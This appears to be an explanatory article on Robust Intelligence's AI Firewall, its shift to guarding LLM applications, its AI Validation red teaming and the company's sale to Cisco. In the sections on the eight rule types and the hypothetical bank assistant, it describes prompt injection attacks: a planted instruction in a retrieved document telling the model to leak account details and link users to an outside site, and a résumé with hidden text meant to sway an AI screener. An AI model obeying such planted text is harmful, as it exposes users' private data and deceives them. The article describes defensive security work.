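# Robust Intelligence's AI Firewall and the company's shift to securing generative AI

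## What was the AI Firewall before 2023, and why did the company replace it?

Robust Intelligence was a San Francisco company that made software for testing and protecting artificial intelligence systems. Yaron Singer, a Harvard computer science professor, founded it in 2019 with his former student Kojin Oshiba, and Cisco bought it in 2024. Its best-known product was the AI Firewall, a name it gave to two different pieces of software. The original AI Firewall checked the data going into predictive models, which output a score or a class for a data record, such as the chance that a payment is fraudulent. The generative AI Firewall, which customers could sign up for by October 2023, checks the prompts and responses of applications built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Both are guardrails, meaning checks outside a model that can flag,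 change or block its inputs or outputs.

In *A Robust Safeguard for Generative AI*, a profile on the website of the company's investor Sequoia Capital, Warner traces the idea to Singer's years as a doctoral student at Berkeley. Singer had built a system that used machine learning to decide how much to pay people for posting advertisements, and it kept producing wrong answers. He attributed the errors to algorithms treating a model's predictions as facts. A route planner, for example, predicts how long each street will take, then uses those predictions to compute the fastest path. If the predictions are wrong, the path is wrong too, and the second step cannot detect the error. Singer wanted a product that would catch such errors before a business acted on them.

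### How the original AI Firewall worked

The Firewall was part of a larger platform, the Robust Intelligence Model Engine (RIME). Version 11 added it as a new mode, according to Robust Intelligence's *RIME v11 Release Note*, and it depended on AI Stress Testing, the platform's suite of automated tests for predictive models.

A customer began by running the stress tests on a dataset and, usually, the model. In version 11 the tests fell into four groups. Abnormal-input tests measured how the model was affected by the kinds of faulty records that occur in live use. Distribution-shift tests measured how far newer data had drifted from older data, and model-behavior tests compared performance across slices of the data. The last group counted common errors in the data. Each result came with an impact score from 0 to 10. For abnormal inputs, the score combined two measurements. One was how much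 the model's predictions or performance changed when the software deliberately introduced a fault into records. The other was the change across records in the customer's evaluation data that already had the fault.

The platform then turned these results into rules. The customer clicked a button to configure a firewall, reviewed the rules, downloaded them as a file, and pasted a few lines of code into the program that ran the live model. The Firewall then checked every incoming record against all the rules and combined the results into one of four verdicts: pass, flag, impute (fill in a value) or block. By default, it flagged a problem record, or blocked it if it could raise errors, according to Robust Intelligence's *Protecting Your Model with AI Firewall*. Engineers could change the response for a single rule, for particular columns, or for everything at once, using the settings listed in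 Robust Intelligence's *RIME AI Firewall*. The dashboard showed only records that did not pass.

The walkthrough in Robust Intelligence's *Deploy AI Firewall Realtime* uses a dataset of research papers sorted by topic. The user takes a valid record, replaces its text with an empty string, and sends it through the Firewall, which returns the verdict "flag". Text lost upstream could otherwise go unnoticed, because a classifier will normally return some topic even for a blank page. Version 11 had also added a stress test for a related fault, which measures whether a model treats an empty string the same as a missing value.

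In a second walkthrough, the Firewall protects a fraud-detection model. The user sets one numeric field to 100,000, and the Firewall flags the record. The user then changes the rule for numeric outliers from "flag" to "block", deletes another field, and resubmits the record, which the Firewall blocks. These demonstrations use planted and rather extreme errors. They show how the Firewall works, but give no figures for how many bad records the rules missed or how many good ones they stopped.

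Robust Intelligence described its favorite example from this period in a post announcing its 2021 funding round. Some vendors, which it did not name, used a class of fraud models whose results changed entirely depending on whether a single alphabetical field was capitalized. Nobody had tampered with the data, but it came from several sources that wrote the same value slightly differently, so capitalization could determine whether a payment looked safe or suspicious. Abnormal-input testing suits this sort of fault well, since the tester can change the formatting without changing the meaning and check whether the prediction changes. The post gives no numbers, and the only evidence for the example is the company's own account.

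The original product mostly protected models from ordinary bad data, which is the subject of both the documentation and the capitalization story. Neither is about inputs that attackers craft to fool a predictive model, though Singer had studied such attacks as an academic. The post's claim that a data scientist could add a Firewall "with a single line of code" seems exaggerated, since the walkthroughs list a stress test, a rules file and a configured client as earlier steps.

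The rules could also run on a whole batch of records at a time. The older software kit on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, has a Firewall command for this called "start continuous test". The term "continuous test" later replaced the name "Firewall".

### Early customers and funding

The product took a while to sell. According to Warner, Singer prepared a pilot for JPMorgan Chase in late 2019 that exposed weaknesses in the bank's predictive models, but the bank turned him down because one of its engineers saw no current need for such a product. Bill Coughran, a partner at Sequoia and a former vice president of engineering at Google, became the first investor and introduced Singer to a more receptive security executive at the bank. In February 2020, a month before the pandemic shutdowns, that executive promised a budget within six months.

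Robust Intelligence made its first sale in September 2020, to the travel company Expedia, after an unsolicited message on LinkedIn. It had no working product, only a convincing mock-up made in Figma, a design program. The founders hoped the contract negotiations would last long enough for the engineers to build the real thing. Expedia used predictive models to estimate whether a customer would buy a room or a ticket at a given price. Its vice president of data science cared at least as much about quality assurance as about security. Many of his researchers had doctorates but little coding experience, and he wanted help finding faults in the models they built.

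Three months before the planned delivery, seven of the company's twelve employees left, discouraged that it had won only one customer in a year and a half. The remaining five delivered on time. Chase then came back, and Deloitte, Intuit and the US government followed. Warner calls the product Expedia bought an AI firewall, but she describes it as checking the accuracy of predictions and testing for vulnerabilities, which is closer to stress testing. The company seems to have used "AI Firewall" in these years sometimes for the live check and sometimes for everything it sold.

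On December 8, 2021, the company announced a $30 million funding round led by the investment firm Tiger Global, with existing investors Sequoia, Harpoon and Engineering Capital also taking part. The next day, SiliconANGLE's *Tiger Global leads $30M round for AI reliability startup Robust Intelligence* (2021) named PayPal and Bosch as users and described the platform as two separate tools. One tested models before release, and the other, a firewall, ran beside them afterward and alerted staff when something went wrong. The report presented the platform as a remedy for unreliable models, with hacking as one of several causes of failure.

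### The January 2023 call

The company's founders told Warner that the change of direction began with a phone call in January 2023. Singer was in Las Vegas with his staff, about to close a multi-year deal worth at least a million dollars with a large consulting and systems integration firm. The firm's managing director for AI called to say that his chief executive had just returned from the World Economic Forum in Davos, where LLMs had dominated the conversation, and now doubted that Robust Intelligence's products were still relevant.

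"All the customers were on hold," Singer recalled, because they would not spend on non-generative AI and did not yet know what they would build instead. He gave two engineers, working under Oshiba, six weeks to build a working prototype of a firewall for generative AI. The team then produced a new version every six weeks, adding test cases, protections and staff each time. Within six months, according to Warner, the entire company had moved to the new work.

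The company replaced the original Firewall because buyers no longer wanted to pay for what it did. Nothing in the account suggests that the product had failed. But the company could not have met the new demand by using the old product to protect chatbots, because chatbots fail in different ways from the models it was built for.

The old rules checked for malformed or out-of-range records, but a prompt is free text and can be dangerous even when it is well formed. The standard example is prompt injection, text that makes an LLM follow instructions its operator did not intend. A user may type it, or someone may hide it in a document that the model will read. Hidden instructions matter more with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application fetches passages from a document store and gives them to the LLM to use in its answer. The output needs checking too, because an LLM, unlike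 a fraud score, can reveal personally identifiable information (PII), data that identifies a person, such as a name with an account number. Singer worried that it would be easy to go from ordinary use of these models to extracting medical or tax records.

The software's design reflected the period before generative AI. Robust Intelligence's *Python SDK Reference*, a manual for controlling the platform from code, lists eight kinds of task that a project could involve, including regression, classification, ranking and detecting objects in images. Of the eight, the closest to writing text is filling in a masked word.

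The story of the call comes from an investor's website and rests largely on the founders' memories, and the client is unnamed. The six weeks and the six months have no other source. However, the dated list of posts in Robust Intelligence's *The AI Security blog* is consistent with the story's outline. In February and early March 2023, the posts were still about bias testing, cloud deployment and governance. The first title about attacking an LLM, "Prompt Injection Attack on GPT-4", dates from March 31, and by June most new posts were about generative AI. That is roughly the pace one would expect if work on a prototype had started in late January.

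### The end of the old Firewall

Robust Intelligence renamed the old product while it was developing the new one, as its *Release Notes* show. In version 2.2 of the platform, the company deprecated the Firewall's programming interface. The commands still worked, but support for them would end with version 2.4. Version 2.3 introduced the replacement, a set of commands for "continuous tests", which run on a regular schedule to track a model's risk and compliance.

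Much of this was renaming. The command that had fetched a project's Firewall now fetched its continuous test, and the company said the new names better described what the commands did. That reason fits the batch mode, which had always used the term "continuous test". The record-by-record check, with its four verdicts, is harder to trace because none of the renamed commands listed in the notes performs it, and the notes give no date for its end. Scheduled testing of predictive models continued, and version 2.6 still supported continuous tests, although by then the company recommended scheduled stress tests instead.

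The release notes are undated, but other details help date them. Robust Intelligence's *RIME in-depth reference* (2022) belongs to version 0.20, so the 2.x series probably began no earlier than 2022. Version 2.1 added support for the programming language Python 3.11, which came out in October 2022, so the deprecation in version 2.2 came later. Version 2.3 included release 2.5.4 of an open-source component that distributes network traffic on Amazon's cloud. An earlier release of that component dates from about April 2023, judging by its age on the tracking page *kubernetes-sigs/aws-load-balancer-controller v2.5.1*, so version 2.3 must have come out after that.

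These clues don't show whether the deprecation came before or after the January call. The company may have retired the old Firewall to reuse the name, but the order of events is too uncertain to show that. Either way, a later software kit from Robust Intelligence has a new set of "firewall" commands, including one to validate traffic, separate from the set the company had withdrawn. The company had good reason to keep the name, which it was already printing with a registered-trademark sign in August 2021.

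Version 2.3 also shows that some engineering for predictive models was still reaching customers after April 2023, which complicates the claim that everyone had moved to generative AI within six months. It introduced a scanner for dangerous code in model files, and an earlier copy of Robust Intelligence's *Release Notes* warns that the scanner worked only for classifiers, not for generative models.

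### When the generative AI Firewall became public

No exact launch date is known. The earliest likely occasion was Robust Intelligence's product announcement of May 4, 2023, *New Capabilities to Stay Ahead of AI Risk* (2023). It came more than three months after the Las Vegas call, so the six-week prototype should have existed by then. The announcement offers testing for generative models and argues that a ChatGPT model is much harder to assess than a regression model, but it does not mention either kind of AI Firewall. The company's blog has no launch post in the next five months.

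Warner reports, without giving a date, that Singer met the first paying customer for the generative product, a Fortune 100 company, at a Cisco conference. He had been invited to speak there after people heard about the new firewall.

The first firm date is October 3, 2023, when Robust Intelligence (2023) invited readers to sign up for access to an AI Firewall that checked the inputs and outputs of LLMs in real time. The post was mainly about a partnership with the database company MongoDB, which the two companies had announced in late September, but it describes the Firewall as an existing product. A press release followed on October 5, which BigDATAwire carried as *Robust Intelligence and MongoDB Partner to Secure Generative AI and Enterprise Data* (2023). The public launch therefore came between early May and the start of October 2023. There may have been no single launch date, since the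 company may have given customers access a few at a time before opening sign-ups to everyone.

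## How do the generative AI Firewall and AI Validation work?

The generative AI Firewall is separate from the LLM it protects, so an application has to send it every message that needs checking. Robust Intelligence published the interface for this on PyPI with version 2.10 of its software. The interface lists the calls a program can make and the types of data exchanged. It consists mostly of names with little explanation, but together with the company's product descriptions it is enough to follow a message through the system.

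### The path of a message

When a user types a question into a chatbot, the application first sends the text to the Firewall in a call named "validate". The Firewall checks the text against its rules and returns the results. If the prompt passes, the application sends it to the LLM. The application then sends the LLM's answer to the Firewall for the same kind of check before the user sees it.

According to a November post by Robust Intelligence (2023), the Firewall blocks inputs that contain prompt injection, sensitive information or prompt extraction, which is an attempt to make the LLM reveal the operator's own instructions. It checks outputs for sensitive information, harmful content and hallucinations, which are false statements that an LLM presents as fact.

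According to Robust Intelligence's *AI Firewall Tutorial*, customers can configure the Firewall to "block or modify" responses. Modifying a response could mean, for example, removing an account number and leaving the rest. The reply to the "validate" call includes an item named "processed request", which may hold the changed text.

The results go back to the application, so its developers presumably have to write the code that acts on them. Customers could also connect the Firewall to a web application firewall, an older kind of filter that screens website traffic. This would block threats automatically, according to Robust Intelligence's *Protect your AI applications with AI Firewall*.

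One installation could serve several applications through separate "firewall instances". The interface had calls to create, change, list and delete instances, and to fetch an instance's current settings. A bank, for example, could run a strict instance for its public chatbot and a more permissive one for its lawyers. Customers could use a service hosted in Robust Intelligence's own private section of Amazon's cloud, or a hybrid version that kept their models and data inside their own network. The choice mattered because the Firewall had to read the messages it checked, including any that contained private data.

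### The eight rule types

The interface has separate settings for eight types of rule but doesn't define them. The table therefore describes what each type can be expected to catch, based on its name.

| Rule | What it can catch |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Attempts to override the operator's instructions |
| PII | Personal data, including types that the customer defines |
| Toxicity | Abusive, hateful or violent language |
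| Off-topic | Questions or answers outside the application's purpose |
| Code detection | Program code in a message |
| Language detection | Text in a language that the application should not handle |
| Token counter | Messages that are too long, measured in tokens, the word fragments that LLMs process |
| Unknown external source | Probably links or references to sources that the operator has not approved |

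The custom PII setting is useful because a general detector may recognize a passport number but miss an identifier specific to one business, such as a bank's internal customer code. Customers could also set how much explicit language to tolerate, which fits the interface's separate "mode" setting for toxicity.

Code detection seems to look for any code, since nothing in its name limits it to malicious code. That would suit a bank's chatbot, which has little reason to receive or write programs, but it would make a programming assistant useless. The token counter addresses prompts attackers write to use as much computing power as possible. Robust Intelligence's *Secure your RAG applications* warns of such prompts, which raise the operator's costs and slow the service for everyone else. A length limit stops the crudest of them, but a short prompt can still ask for a very long answer, so limiting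 prompts alone would not cap the cost.

The purpose of the "unknown external source" rule is the least clear. One likely use is to guard against phishing links, since the company warns that instructions hidden in a document can make a model give a user such a link.

The interface also has fields for details about what a rule found. For prompt injection, these appear to include the attacker's objective and technique. Other fields identify the exact text that triggered a rule and the part of the request it came from. An operator would need such details to work out why the Firewall blocked a harmless message.

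Harmless messages are also the reason for the sensitivity setting. Suppose a customer writes, "Please ignore my last message, I found the card." This is harmless, but it resembles the wording of some prompt injections. A more sensitive rule will catch more real attacks but also wrongly flag or block more harmless messages (false positives). The interface shows the setting but not its levels or how each one changes a decision. An operator would have to learn that from other documentation or by experiment.

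### How the rules probably recognize bad text

The names in the interface suggest two methods of detection. Some refer to model predictions, including text classification, in which a trained model gives text a label and usually a score. Another refers to YARA, a pattern-matching tool that security analysts use to identify malware. An analyst writes a rule describing strings or patterns, and YARA reports any file or text that matches.

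An earlier test release of version 2.10 from Robust Intelligence used longer names that show how some of the items fit together. Information about a model and information about YARA both belong to the record of how the Firewall evaluated a rule. Judging from these names, the Firewall probably combined classifiers with signatures, which are fixed patterns taken from known attacks, but the names do not show which rules used which method.

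Combining signatures with a classifier would make sense. A signature is quick to add when a new attack appears, and an analyst can see exactly why it matched, but an attacker may evade it by changing a few words. A classifier is more likely to catch new wording, but its mistakes are harder to predict. Robust Intelligence said it collected attack techniques from open and closed sources and used them to update the Firewall's detections. Signatures would be a convenient way to make these updates between classifier releases.

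### A bank's support assistant

In a hypothetical example, a bank's support assistant uses RAG to answer questions from help documents. A customer asks how to replace a lost card. The question is short, polite, on topic and free of personal data, so no rule should act. The operator sees the number of checked requests rise by one, with nothing flagged.

The assistant then retrieves a document about lost cards. Someone has planted an invisible instruction in it for the LLM to add the customer's account details to its reply and direct the customer to an outside website. The prompt injection rule should act here. The company said the Firewall blocks such instructions before they reach the model. For this to work during a conversation, the application has to send the Firewall both the customer's question and the retrieved passage. If it sends only the question, which is harmless, the Firewall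 will pass it without checking the planted instruction.

The bank could also catch the document earlier. In June, Robust Intelligence (2024) announced a connection to Canopy, an open-source tool for building RAG applications from the database company Pinecone. With scanning switched on, the Firewall checks documents as they are uploaded. If it detects a prompt injection, the uploader gets an error message and nothing enters the index. The company's example was a résumé with invisible text that causes an AI screening tool to rate the applicant highly. Early scanning is useful because one planted document could affect every customer whose question retrieves it. But scanning on upload will not find anything planted before the bank turned it on.

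If both checks miss the hidden line and the LLM follows it, the answer will contain an account number. The PII rule should detect the number if the bank has defined its account-number format or the built-in types cover it. The "unknown external source" rule might also flag the link. The application can then withhold the answer or show a version without the number. This last check gives the bank some protection even when the earlier checks miss the attack, because an account number looks the same however the attacker worded the instructions.

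That is also a weakness, because an account number looks the same whether it belongs to the customer asking or to a stranger, and nothing in the interface suggests that the PII rule checks who the user is. A bank that wanted its assistant to tell customers their own account numbers would need another way to decide who may see which number.

The operator learns about these events mainly through dashboards. Robust Intelligence offered a ready-made dashboard through the monitoring company Datadog. It shows the percentage of requests flagged, the number of flags on inputs and on outputs, and a chart of the reasons. In the bank's case, a prompt injection caught at the second step should appear as a flagged input, and PII caught at the third step as a flagged output, each with its reason. Datadog's *Robust Intelligence AI Firewall* lists two running counts as the underlying measurements, which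 are how often an application called the Firewall and how often the Firewall evaluated a rule.

Counts can show a sudden rise in attacks, but not what anyone wrote. To examine a single event, an operator would need the logs, which Robust Intelligence (2024) made searchable in a product from the security company CrowdStrike. Logs can also reveal attacks in which each message may look ordinary on its own. In its October 2023 post about MongoDB, Robust Intelligence gave the example of model extraction, in which someone copies a model's behavior by sending it many queries.

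### Four groups of failure

Robust Intelligence sorted failures into four groups. Abuse failures include toxicity, bias, hate speech, violence, sexual content, disinformation and malicious code. Privacy failures include leaks of PII, other data or information about the model. Integrity failures are answers that are false, off topic or against the operator's policy. Availability failures are overloaded services and inflated computing costs.

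The groups closely match a classification of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which Robust Intelligence helped to write. It sorts attacks by the attacker's objective. The earlier edition, which covered only predictive models, listed three objectives: making a system less available, making its output wrong, and obtaining private data. The next edition added an objective for generative AI called abuse, which means using a model's abilities to produce harmful material.

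The company kept the headings but also included unintended failures under them. An LLM can hallucinate or insult a customer without being attacked. Robust Intelligence's *AI Security and Safety Taxonomy* classes protection against attack as security and the prevention of unintended harm as safety, and the company offers to handle both. The difference often doesn't matter for a filter that reads outputs, since a leaked account number needs blocking whatever caused the leak.

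Some of the eight rules each belong to a single group. Toxicity falls under abuse, PII under privacy, off-topic answers under integrity and the token counter under availability. Prompt injection is a method of attack that can cause a failure in any of the four groups.

The company promised a hallucination check several times, but the version 2.10 interface has no separate configuration for factual consistency. Its November 2023 post listed "factual inconsistency" among the reasons the Firewall could give for flagging a message. According to its description of RAG security, the Firewall compares the answer with the user's question and with the content of the connected database. The MongoDB post proposed using MongoDB's search product as a "fact database".

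The check may still have existed. It may have needed no settings, or the company may have provided it through another part of the software. The interface and the product descriptions may also date from different times.

Even if such a check works, it can establish only that an answer agrees with the database, which may be wrong. If the bank's help document gives an old fee for replacing a card, an answer quoting that fee would agree with the document but be false. The company's claim that the comparison ensures accuracy is therefore too strong.

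### What AI Validation does

The Firewall checks messages while an application is running, and AI Validation tests the model itself before and after release. The earliest dated use found of the name "AI Validation" is in a post of June 12, 2024 (Robust Intelligence, 2024), but the company was already offering this work in May 2023 as "generative AI model testing" and "continuous validation". The company sold the Firewall alongside AI Validation under the heading "AI Protection", and Cisco later kept both under the names AI Model and Application Validation and AI Runtime Protection.

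AI Validation begins by scanning models, data and files for signs of tampering. Robust Intelligence's *Identify model vulnerabilities with AI Validation* gives the example of malicious pickle files. Pickle is a common format for saving Python objects, including trained models, and a pickle file can run code on the computer that opens it. A company that downloads a free model from the internet could therefore be attacked before the model answers any questions. The Firewall would not detect this attack because it checks only messages.

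The second part is algorithmic red teaming, automated testing that searches for inputs that make a model misbehave. AI Validation sends thousands of inputs to the model, and other software analyzes the answers. The customer only has to provide the address where the model accepts requests, so the method can also test models whose internal workings the customer cannot see.

The company claimed that the tests covered "over 150" security and safety categories. It named 18 kinds of failure across the four groups, so the larger figure presumably divides these more finely or also counts methods of attack. Elsewhere on the same product page, it wrote of "hundreds of attack techniques and threat categories". The number of categories also does not show how many inputs AI Validation tried in each category or how difficult they were.

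Customers could automate the tests. The June 2024 post describes a connection to MLflow, an open-source tool from Databricks that many teams use to track their models. When a developer registers a new model there, AI Validation starts testing it. Robust Intelligence advised testing at regular intervals and after every change to a model, partly because fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) can weaken a model's safety training. AI Validation then automatically writes a report that relates the results to published standards.

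### From test results to guardrails

Customers could run the Firewall alone with standard protections, or have AI Validation use its test results to recommend guardrails for a particular model's weaknesses. A sample screen on the product page lists the top threats found as violence, sensitive information, prompt extraction and malicious code, and the recommended rules as prompt injection, PII detection, unknown external source and toxicity. Code detection is not among the rules, even though malicious code is one of the threats. The screen is an advertisement and may not come from a real test, but it suggests that the company did not simply match each threat to the rule with the most similar name.

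The company's descriptions differ on how much of this was automatic. In some, AI Validation recommends guardrails and the customer decides whether to use them, while in others the guardrails are configured automatically. The company also doesn't specify in these descriptions what the tailoring changed. Judging by the interface, it could turn rules on and off or adjust their sensitivity.

Robust Intelligence also used red teaming in a second process that did not depend on any one customer's tests. The company's *Securing the AI Transformation* describes an engine that combines red teaming, intelligence about new attacks and a mapping of policies to generate example inputs that expose weaknesses. The company used these examples to improve both AI Validation and the Firewall. Customers who never bought AI Validation should therefore still have benefited from red teaming through updates to the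 standard protections.

Robust Intelligence had already used stress-test results to configure the original AI Firewall several years earlier, but that version depended more heavily on the test. Whether a value in a bank's payment records is abnormal depends on the other records, so the stress test was needed to determine which values to flag. The generative Firewall can detect an insult or a common prompt injection without a prior test of the model it protects, so the company could sell it separately.

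A bank would also want its PII rule switched on regardless of what AI Validation found, because a model that leaked nothing in several thousand tests might still leak something to a real customer. The test results are more useful for less obvious decisions, such as whether a model resists prompt injection well enough for the bank to make its prompt injection rule less sensitive and block fewer harmless messages.

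## How did the company recast itself, and what did its partnerships add?

Robust Intelligence rebuilt its product within months, but its description of itself changed more slowly. In June 2021, its notice of a talk by Singer, *How To Secure AI Systems @ Stanford MLSys Seminar* (2021), already mentioned "firewall systems for AI". The problem it described was models making wrong predictions that nobody noticed. That December, the company's funding announcement defined the AI Firewall as software that "wraps around an AI model to protect it from making mistakes". Besides the fraud models, the announcement's examples included lenders and insurers that wrongly turned people away because a model had learned from biased data.

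The company's next slogan was "integrity", which it introduced as "ML:Integrity" on its blog in August 2022. An undated company profile, Robust Intelligence's *We instill integrity in AI-based decision making*, combined the new slogan with the old definition of the Firewall. By March 2023 the company described itself as "the end-to-end AI integrity company" in the press release that became SalesTechStar's *Robust Intelligence Releases the AI Risk Database to Evaluate Supply Chain Risk*.

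In its product announcement of May 4, 2023, Robust Intelligence argued that AI integrity had gone from a "nice to have" to a "must have" because generative models were harder to assess, companies were building on models made by others, and regulators were taking an interest. It promised protection from "AI risk", which covered ethical and operational problems as well as security. In August 2023 it was still calling itself a leader in AI risk management.

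That autumn, "security" became the company's main word for what it sold. In October it was offering MongoDB's customers "AI security", and by February Robust Intelligence (2024) was describing an "end-to-end AI security platform". On its 2024 home page, the company promised "End-to-end security for AI applications" but kept the older line "ML Integrity, Delivered". The new wording suited a wider group of buyers. The 2021 announcement was about data scientists who spent their days fixing broken models, while the 2024 home page was also aimed at security and compliance teams.

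The company's customer list changed much less than its slogans. In an August 2023 announcement about AI risk management, it named six organizations that trusted it. In October it named six that trusted it "for AI security", including five from the August list: ADP, JPMorgan Chase, Expedia, Deloitte and the US Department of Defense. Some of these were customers before the shift to generative AI, so the list is poor evidence of who had bought the generative AI Firewall.

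### Who had the first AI firewall?

Cisco credits Robust Intelligence with "the industry's first AI Firewall", and Warner makes the same claim on Sequoia's website. The claim is best supported for the name. The company was using "AI Firewall" as a trademark by August 2021, and the term appeared in the press that December, when *The Israeli Harvard professor who raised $30 million* (Shulman, 2021) described an AI Firewall that stops data that leads to errors. But that was the original product, which was built for predictive models.

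Arthur, a New York company that sold software for monitoring models, publicly claimed to have a firewall for LLMs before Robust Intelligence did. On May 4, 2023, it launched Arthur Shield as "the first firewall for large language models" (Arthur, 2023). Robust Intelligence probably had a working prototype by then, but its first dated invitation to use the generative version of its firewall came in October.

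Arthur Shield was also much closer to the generative AI Firewall than Robust Intelligence's own 2021 product was. Shield sat in front of an LLM and checked its inputs and outputs for leaked personal data, toxic language, false answers and attempts to get around safety controls. Customers could adjust the filters. Arthur's chief executive, Adam Wenchel, told VentureBeat that his researchers had done pioneering work on using LLMs to judge the output of other LLMs.

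Arthur may well have been the first to sell an LLM filter as a firewall, but others were already working on the same problem. The chip maker Nvidia had recently announced NeMo Guardrails, which gave developers a language for writing rules about what an LLM application could say. Wenchel said that guardrails were aimed more at developers, while Arthur's product was for organizations that wanted to stop real attacks, but this is a difference in customers more than in function.

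Vendors in this market use "first" loosely. Another vendor, Superagent, announced "the world's first firewall purpose-built for AI systems" in *Introducing AI Firewall*, an undated post by homanp. Superagent called the product AI Firewall, a name that Robust Intelligence had marked as a trademark.

### Compliance documents and the AI Risk Database

Some of the company's older business carried over into the new one. In May 2023 it offered checklists for meeting AI regulations and a tool for building model cards, short documents that describe a model and its test results. One use was the bias audit that New York City requires for automated hiring tools. A year later AI Validation also generated model cards, but these related the results to security standards from organizations such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses.

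The company's interest in supply-chain risk, the danger of using models and files from strangers, also predated the shift. It published a post on the dangers of pickle files in January 2022. On March 29, 2023, it released the AI Risk Database, a free public resource on supply-chain risk that covered more than 170,000 models from two public collections, Hugging Face and PyTorch Hub (Robust Intelligence, *Introducing the AI Risk Database*, 2023).

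The database listed the files in each version of a model, so users could see when a suspicious file also appeared in other models. A scanner searched the files for commands that could run code on the user's computer. Some models also had risk scores for security, fairness and operation. The security tests used inputs designed to fool the model, such as text with letters replaced by look-alikes. The operational tests used ordinary variations, such as typing errors or flipped images. Many of these tests came from the company's own stress-testing suite, so the database continued part of its predictive-model business as a free service.

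The first results showed that public models were fragile. Half of the image classifiers tested failed on 38% of the simple image changes and 40% of the deliberate attacks. Half of the language models tested failed on 14% of the hostile text changes. The file scan found risky commands in dozens of collections of model files, but every case up to then appeared to be harmless or meant for demonstration or research. Some of the research files were the company's own. These findings were less alarming than the company's heading, which referred to "significant vulnerabilities".

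The scores had two weaknesses. The company advertised comprehensive test results for all 170,000 models, but it tested only those whose makers had named a dataset that it could find, so many models probably had no test-based score. It also graded each model against the others, so a model could score well because most of the others were worse, and a buyer couldn't tell from the score whether the model was safe to use.

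### What the partnerships did

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, was the first partner of the period. On August 9, 2023, MITRE (2023) announced an open-source version of the database and a plan to host it alongside ATLAS, its catalog of attacks on AI systems. By then the database covered 260,000 models, according to Robust Intelligence (2023). Researchers at Indiana University were adding a tool that checks the source code behind a model for publicly reported flaws. The university's Kelley School of Business acknowledged a gift from Robust Intelligence in connection with the work.

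MITRE went on to host the database. *Explore AI Supply Chain Risk with the AI Risk Database*, MITRE's page for it, lets users report risks and vote on the reports. The report with the most votes has five and describes a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. No other listed report has more than one vote, which suggests that few people voted. The partnership gave the database a more neutral host but had no direct connection to the Firewall.

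Robust Intelligence's partnership with MongoDB applied the Firewall's usual checks to RAG. MongoDB's Atlas Vector Search finds stored passages whose meaning is close to a user's question, which makes it a natural source of documents for RAG. The Firewall used the search product as its fact database, and the arrangement worked with any commercial or open-source LLM. Singer announced the partnership in London in late September 2023 with MongoDB's head of security, Lena Smart. Robust Intelligence wrote that customers "will" be able to send Firewall logs to MongoDB, so that feature may not have been ready.

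The Datadog integration of November 2023 made the Firewall easier to monitor but did not change what it could detect. The customer installed a small Datadog program beside the Firewall to collect its counts of requests and rule evaluations. Staff could then set alerts in a tool they already used for their other software. This is one of the better-documented integrations, with installation steps published by Robust Intelligence and a page on Datadog's site.

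The CrowdStrike integration followed in April 2024, and the Pinecone and MLflow integrations in June. The MLflow integration made AI Validation's test results available in MLflow next to the model, where security and compliance staff could check them without asking the developers for a separate report. Unlike the MongoDB and Datadog integrations, it worked before a model went into service.

The last big partnership was with F5, which sells services that block attacks and malicious bots before they reach web applications. F5 (2024) announced it on August 6, 2024. Customers of F5's Distributed Cloud Services could route an AI application's traffic through the Firewall, alongside the checks that F5 already ran on ordinary web traffic.

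This arrangement put the Firewall on the network path, where a security team could manage it along with its other defenses. But if the Firewall filtered only traffic between the customer and the application, it would probably have missed instructions planted in a retrieved document, as in the earlier bank example.

### Integrations and endorsements

The company's website mixed working integrations with testimonials, some of which had little to do with the generative Firewall. On the Firewall's page, Robust Intelligence quoted a Databricks executive, Roger Murff, praising "machine learning integrity through continuous testing". He was probably praising the earlier testing product, since the quote closely resembles the language of the partnership the two companies had announced in December 2022, before Robust Intelligence shifted to securing generative AI.

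The page also included a statement from an executive at the Japanese technology company NEC, who said NEC was working with Robust Intelligence to evaluate LLMs, including NEC's own Japanese-language model. The executive described a testing project and didn't mention the Firewall. Smart did, saying it "solves this critical problem" of security when companies add their own data to LLMs, but she was speaking as a partner in a joint announcement and offered no results.

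The company also listed an integration with watsonx.ai, IBM's platform for building AI applications. Robust Intelligence described it in one sentence as real-time protection against safety and security threats, without saying where the Firewall ran or which messages it checked.

In February 2024, Robust Intelligence also joined NIST's AI safety consortium, but membership does not mean that NIST approved its products. The company's partner page, *Partnering across the ecosystem to deliver AI security*, includes a disclaimer that NIST does not evaluate or endorse commercial products in the consortium.

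### The first generative AI customer

The first paying customer for the generative product was the Fortune 100 company that Singer met at a Cisco conference. The company began with a pilot, which Warner reports "revealed major vulnerabilities in their system". Warner does not name the company or describe the vulnerabilities.

She gives more detail about a broader discovery, that companies fine-tuning existing models to make them cheaper and more accurate were also exposing them to new security risks. After Robust Intelligence presented its findings, the customer immediately extended its contract. The company later used the discovery to argue for testing, in a May 2024 post titled "Fine-Tuning LLMs Breaks Their Safety and Security Alignment".

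If Warner's account is right, the customer stayed because of what the tests found. She doesn't report that a filter stopped any attacks during the pilot. That may help explain why the company went on to sell AI Validation alongside the Firewall.

### The sale to Cisco

Cisco had invested in Robust Intelligence a couple of years before buying it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco snaps up AI model and data security startup Robust Intelligence* (2024). Cisco was also on the company's list of customers from October 2023.

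On August 26, 2024, less than three weeks after the F5 announcement, Cisco announced that it intended to buy the company. Cisco did not disclose a price. Warner puts the bid at $400 million and writes that Singer accepted it after receiving three other offers. Singer had concluded that LLMs were spreading faster than his company could grow. Cisco's page about Robust Intelligence dates the acquisition to October 2024.

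The reported price was up to twice the company's last valuation, which the Israeli newspaper Calcalist estimated at more than $200 million. Calcalist also reported that the company had raised $44 million in all, which matches the three rounds Shulman listed in 2021, of $3 million, $11 million and $30 million. Robust Intelligence therefore seems to have funded its change of direction mostly from sales and from money it had raised for its earlier business, although the size of Cisco's investment is unknown.

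Cisco used Robust Intelligence's technology as a foundation for Cisco AI Defense, which it launched in January 2025 (AiSeek, *Cisco adds Claude Mythos to AI Defense for AI red teaming*, 2026). The product combines an inventory of a company's AI systems with supply-chain scanning, algorithmic red teaming and guardrails. Robust Intelligence had sold versions of the last three. AI Defense had about 400 to 500 customers by November 2026, according to Narcisi's *Cisco Puts Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Behind AI Defense Red Teaming* (2026).

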